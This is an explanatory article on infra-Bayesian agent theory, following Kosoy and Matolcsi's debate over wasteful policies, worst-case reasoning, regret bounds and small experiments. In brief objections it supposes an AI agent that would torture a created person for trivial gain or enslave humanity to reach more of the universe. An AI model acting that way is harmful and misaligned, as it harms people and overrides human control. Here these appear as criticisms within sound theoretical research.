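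If the agent always plays X, Murphy always shows the bad observation, and the loss is 1 per turn. No policy can guarantee less. A wasteful policy plays X except on the turn after a good observation, when it plays Y. Murphy could make the agent waste 0.1 by showing a good observation, but he would give up a loss of 1 to do so, so he never does. The loss is again 1 per turn, which makes the wasteful policy optimal too. (Kosoy adds the condition that γ is large enough, but the calculation works for every γ.) In a real environment where every observation is good, the agent loses 0.1 on every turn after the first, although it could have lost nothing.

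Kosoy's first idea for excluding such policies was to require more than low regret. She called a policy *robustly optimal* for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. Game theorists similarly ask whether an equilibrium persists when players make small mistakes. Suppose that on each turn there is a small probability ε of a good observation whatever Murphy does. Always playing X then has an expected loss of 1 − ε per turn, while the wasteful policy's is about 0.1ε higher. Always playing X is therefore the only optimal policy, however small ε is.

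Kosoy proposed that a learning algorithm should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, or for a law close to it. This requirement would imply low regret but be stricter. She conjectured that a robust version of the Bayes-optimal policy would meet it whenever any policy could.

She soon withdrew the proposal because an environment can satisfy several laws at once. Suppose that playing Y after a good observation always brings another good observation, and that Murphy is otherwise unconstrained. The "wasteful" policy is optimal under this law because, after a good observation, Y incurs a loss of 0.1 and secures another good observation, while X lets Murphy inflict a loss of 1. Any environment that satisfies this stricter law also satisfies the law that allows everything. But the two laws' robustly optimal policies choose different actions after a good observation, so the agent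 cannot converge to both.

Requiring low regret avoids this conflict, since one policy can have low regret on both laws. Kosoy and Pathak note that if Murphy uses only part of the freedom a law gives him, the learner cannot tell that law from a stricter one but can still achieve low regret.

Kosoy considered requiring only convergence to a robustly optimal policy for some stricter version of the true law. She was unsure how useful this would be. Her example shows why, since the wasteful policy is robustly optimal for one of the stricter versions, so it would meet this requirement even where Y has no effect.

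One could instead start from the law that the environment is oblivious. Playing Y can then never improve later observations, and always playing X is the only robustly optimal policy for this law and for every stricter version of it. But Kosoy would have to restrict what Murphy can see to express this law in her formalism, and she did not know whether the robustness requirement would then be consistent. She guessed that it would be consistent if the agent could make random choices that Murphy cannot observe. Allowing such choices would make it harder to model Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards the agent according to a forecast of its choice.

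Kosoy even wondered whether advanced agents should always avoid dominated actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but two players who reason identically do better if both cooperate. If advanced agents should reason this "superrational" way, a ban on dominated actions would be a mistake.

The low-regret requirement alone can rule out some wasteful policies. If the class also contains the environment in which the observations are fair coin flips, the policy in Kosoy's example does not learn the class. It plays Y on about half its turns in that environment, so its regret there is about 0.05 however long the agent lives. A wasteful policy can pass this test only if it limits its waste to patterns of luck that the class does not cover, as in Matolcsi's square-free example.

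Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never finish learning that the stove always burns. A rich enough prior always includes some way that touching the stove might improve the rest of the world, so the agent always has a reason to explore. The only exception is an agent with a perfect model of its environment, and such an agent is never surprised by good luck.

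Exploration is a good reason not to demand that the agent give up the stove completely, but it does not justify frequent burns. When the true environment is in the class and touching the stove has no benefits there, low regret forces the share of turns spent on it towards 0 as γ tends to 1. Unexplained luck lets the agent keep touching the stove on a fixed share of turns, which was half or even all of them in the example with losses of 1.5 and 1. The agent can do this without any hypothesis that favours the stove, so exploration does not fully answer Matolcsi's objection.

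### How pessimistic is the agent?

The objection belongs to a wider dispute about planning for the worst case. One reader of the original infra-Bayesian posts pointed out that, in the worst case, he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he did not choose his policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. It assumes the worst within each law, but it has a prior over many laws, and one of them may cap the probability of a stroke at a low value. The agent can learn this law and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about things it has no way of knowing.

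The prior also limits the influence of very pessimistic laws. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to a law under which strokes are rare and 5% to the law that anything can happen. Under the second law, Murphy causes a fatal stroke immediately, whatever the agent does. This adds the same amount to the average loss of every policy, so the agent chooses as if only the first law mattered.

This answers the objection that the agent would be paralysed by imaginary disasters. The hot stove problem arises for a different reason: the world turns out better than the agent's laws guarantee. A prior helps with that only if it includes laws that explain the better outcomes, and Matolcsi had asked where such laws would come from.

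He raised another objection to pessimism in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023). Suppose an agent thinks repeating the same suffering many times is not much worse than causing it once. If it assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, it will assume that countless copies of every possible torture already exist, perhaps inside quarks, so adding one more makes almost no difference. The agent would be willing to create and torture a person so that a child could have an ice cream, since it does not assume that the universe is already full of ice creams.

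Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's laws allow anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that are part of the physical universe, makes this assumption because it gives the hypotheses convenient mathematical properties. She did not know whether those properties were necessary, and mentioned other possible ways to avoid the conclusion. Her reply shows that worst-case reasoning alone does not lead to the torture example. But a law against hidden suffering would be harder to learn than a law about strokes, because the agent would never observe a violation.

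## What has been proved since, and the dispute over the agenda's promise

On the day he published *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi also published a mostly critical review of the whole research programme, which he had spent three months reading and thinking about. He had expected from the long pages of formulas that the theory already solved a large part of its problems, but he found many definitions, some conjectures, and very few useful properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for classical ones. He didn't hold this against Kosoy, because the problems are hard and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years.

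### Matolcsi's review

Matolcsi compared infra-Bayesianism with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which minimises its expected loss under a Solomonoff prior over all computable environments. AIXI learns extremely slowly, which infra-Bayesianism does not address. It does address non-realizability, and Matolcsi thought it an improvement there, though he could not tell how large the improvement was or how to extend it.

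He also doubted that idealised agents reveal much about real AI systems. The argument that they do uses chess as an example. Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero both play roughly like minimax, an algorithm that considers every possible continuation of the game. Minimax would take far too long to run, but one can prove that it never falls for the scholar's mate, a well-known quick checkmate, and so expect that strong players won't either. It would be much harder to predict this by studying Kasparov's neurons.

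Matolcsi used Napoleon as a counterexample. He expected the first AI systems able to defeat humanity to be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, but able to copy themselves. Napoleon somewhat resembled an ideal agent, since he had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisation better would not have helped the British generals predict his movements.

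Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree about how closely AI systems will approximate an ideal agent by the time they become dangerous, and neither example settles that. Kosoy hopes that people will build the first such systems on principles they understand, or will understand deep learning well enough to see which ideal it approximates. Matolcsi thought that the first such systems would probably come from opaque training methods.

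Matolcsi advised newcomers to choose a problem and try to build their own framework before spending months on Kosoy's. He thought they would probably fail, but would then better understand why she made her choices. For those interested in non-realizability, he recommended a shorter attempt, since infra-Bayesianism might offer real insights there.

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent cannot regard anything as worse than that thing not existing. Kosoy agreed that this was a serious problem, but suggested that in a finite universe a region of torment would take up room that the agent could use for something good. Matolcsi replied that the agent might still enslave humanity for a while to reach more of the universe. The regret bounds discussed below do not depend on physicalism.

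Matolcsi ended by hoping that someone would write a follow-up in a year or two. Among other questions, he wanted it to address whether researchers understood performance guarantees in general environments any better by then.

### Internal and external results

Two months later, Matolcsi and Kosoy argued about what would count as progress. Matolcsi distinguished *internal* results, which matter only to people already using a theory, from *external* ones, which answer questions people were asking before the theory existed. In complex analysis, Cauchy's integral formula is internal, while the proof of the prime number theorem is external because people cared about prime numbers before anyone had studied complex functions. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the other infra-Bayesian theorems as internal.

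Kosoy thought the boundary was less clear, because theorems about complex functions are already external if those functions are the natural way to state the original problem. Her own problem was to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and she regarded infra-Bayesianism as part of it. She agreed that bandits are very simple toy models, but saw theorems about them as possible steps towards much stronger regret bounds. One could imagine a bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general AI, and it would be odd to call that result internal.

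A limit on an agent's losses in a world it cannot fully describe is an external result by Matolcsi's test, because people wanted such limits before infra-Bayesianism existed. But the limit is useful only if the hypothesis class contains a true law with a good worst-case value, so the usefulness of the bandit theorems depends on whether such laws exist.

### Is there a rich but tractable prior?

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could specify a class of laws detailed enough to give good guarantees but small enough for an agent to hold. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. Her first example was the *bounded Solomonoff prior*, which considers only programs that run within some limit. She said it almost works and is intractable only because P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

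Cryptography shows the difficulty. A short program can turn a secret key into a long sequence that looks random. Because the program is short, it has a fairly high prior probability, but an agent that sees only the sequence may have no practical way to find it. The difficulty would disappear if the agent had a device that instantly solved every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Kosoy inferred that the prior fails for a complicated reason, which might not apply to a slightly different prior.

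Her second argument was that deep learning uses simple algorithms and works in many domains. She thought this very likely had a mathematical explanation, probably a rich and tractable prior. She also mentioned *Turing reinforcement learning*, her proposal for agents that represent hypotheses symbolically and learn about them by running computations. Such an agent can consider a hypothesis without working out all its consequences, much as people can use a physical theory without solving all its equations.

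These are reasons to look for such a prior, and Kosoy did not claim to have constructed one. The success of deep learning is good evidence that an algorithm can learn a lot in practice, but it does not show which laws a network has learned. Without those laws, there is no worst-case value from which to calculate a limit on the network's losses.

### Bounds for very many actions

Kosoy's thesis answers part of Matolcsi's request. When there are few actions, an agent can try them all, and known algorithms keep its total regret over N turns to the order of √(AN), where A is the number of actions. Kosoy studied bandits with very many or infinitely many actions, where the agent has to infer from the outcomes of some actions which outcomes the law allows for others.

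In one of her examples, an agent sets the traffic lights at two junctions every day. One junction is on the road from a residential area to the beach, the other is on the road to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The law fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The agent has to learn these two numbers. The law does not limit how residents divide their trips between the two destinations, and that split may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

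Kosoy's formula for waiting times implies that giving both junctions the same timings is optimal against Murphy. If the timings differ, Murphy sends all the leisure traffic through the junction with the longer wait. If nearly everyone actually goes to the beach every day, other timings would be better, but an agent can have low regret without finding them.

Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N, her algorithm's total regret is at most of the order of

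(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N

The average regret per turn therefore falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the agent needs four times as many turns to halve it. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each law, which is two in the traffic example. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the outcome, like a condition number in numerical analysis. S is the sine of an angle between the law and the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. When S is small, an outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome that satisfies them exactly, so a small error about the law can lead to a large error about the worst case. The number of actions does not appear in the bound because the algorithm only plays actions that are best under some law in the class.

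Kosoy proved that any bound of this kind must depend on R, S and D_Z, but left open whether it must also depend on D_W. If the laws also differ clearly in what they allow after the actions that matter, regret grows only logarithmically with N.

The theorem requires laws made up of equations, such as "the expected number of trips is 0.6". Inequalities, such as "at most 0.6", can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructed a family of laws in D dimensions that come closer and closer to inequalities, and showed that regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 that is N^0.9, so the agent needs about a thousand times as many turns to halve its average regret. This matters for Matolcsi's question because the laws people proposed for the hot stove, with an average loss of at most c, are inequalities. Inequalities need not be hard to learn when there are few actions. The law in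 Matolcsi's infra-bandit, a probability between 17% and 31%, is also an inequality, and the simple policy for infra-bandits learns it.

### When is a class of laws learnable?

Appel and Kosoy looked for a test that applies to any class of laws. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for classical hypotheses. At each turn, the agent has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions. Some laws are so close to this estimate that the agent's next action would hardly help to tell them apart from it. The coefficient measures how far the agent may fall short of what one of these laws would let it guarantee:

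dec(ε) = the minimum over p of the maximum over M of (the best guaranteed reward under M − the estimated reward of p)

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, and M ranges over the laws whose average distance from the estimate is at most ε when actions are drawn from p. The agent can keep the coefficient low by choosing actions that do well under all nearby laws, or actions whose outcomes would distinguish the estimate from the laws under which the agent does badly.

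A law counts as close if it allows the estimate, even if it also allows many other possibilities. For example, an estimate that a coin shows heads half the time is at distance 0 from the law that it shows heads between 40% and 60% of the time. Appel and Kosoy also replaced the sharp limit ε with a gradual one, because they could not otherwise bound the regret on laws just outside the limit.

The upper bound on regret over T turns is roughly 2T · dec(√(β/T)), plus a term for overoptimistic estimates. Here β bounds the total error of the estimates. For a finite class of N laws, β = ln(2N/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If δ is 0.001, going from a thousand laws to a million raises β only from 14.5 to 21.4. The agent therefore needs little extra experience to learn a much larger class, although it may need far more computation.

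The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions stray from it. Another bettor makes money if the market overestimates the rewards. This last bettor is needed because a prediction can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. If the law is "at least 0.7" and the real reward is always 0.8, the market could predict 0.9 forever without contradicting the law. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept making money would eventually have more than that total, so the errors must stay small.

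Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q less than 1. If it shrinks as fast as some power and good enough estimates are available, their algorithm keeps regret below T^q for some q less than 1. The upper and lower bounds do not always match. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

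For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z, as in the best classical bounds. The other application is to worlds that restart every H steps and have S visible states and A actions. The new bound on regret over T episodes is of the order of H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). The new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, or 20 million for ten states and two actions, with rewards on the same scale and constants left out.

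The proof of this second result bears on Matolcsi's question. The class of all laws for such a world is infinite-dimensional, but the agent doesn't have to learn them all. Each law has a simpler substitute that recommends one action for each state and step and puts a single inequality on what follows that action. The substitute is true whenever the original law is, and low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the original. With ten states and ten steps, about 1,100 numbers and 100 recommended actions are enough to specify a substitute.

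This makes the class of laws smaller without weakening the guarantee, but someone still has to choose the states. It is easy to include a true law, since the law that allows everything is true of every world, but much harder to include one with a good worst-case value. The theorems do not show how many states that would take in the real world.

The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T. Kosoy and Pathak point to a related case in which efficient learning is possible because the adversary cannot concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes and the learner has a device that finds the best-fitting hypothesis. That learner knows the adversary's limits in advance, while an infra-Bayesian agent has to discover them. On the other hand, that learner has to compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight,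 which is harder than reaching a worst-case value.

### Experiments with small agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Azam and colleagues built a working agent for bandits and Newcomb's problem. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a visible box contains $1 and a closed box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent always chose correctly. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment does not test Kosoy's claim about learning. Kosoy claims that in repeated games of this kind, a classical agent can fail to reach the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the game does not depend on what the agent would do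 in situations that never arise.

In another experiment, one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for whichever kind of world is worse.

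| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution lost it a lot of reward. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 turns, in which it typically chose the worse arm 99 times. If the medians are typical, it does better than the Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

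This experiment does not test non-realizability in Matolcsi's sense either. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses always include the true world, and it does badly only because it starts with the wrong probabilities.

A simpler experiment does involve a world that the classical agents cannot describe. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change on every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The classical agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

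They also report that their agent's regret remains linear, meaning that it can keep losing a fixed amount per turn, because they measure regret against the best action in the actual world. If the first arm always pays with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per turn by this measure, although its regret against Murphy is zero. It never switches because it has only one law and therefore nothing to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent with narrower intervals in its hypothesis class could learn that the first arm reliably pays more.
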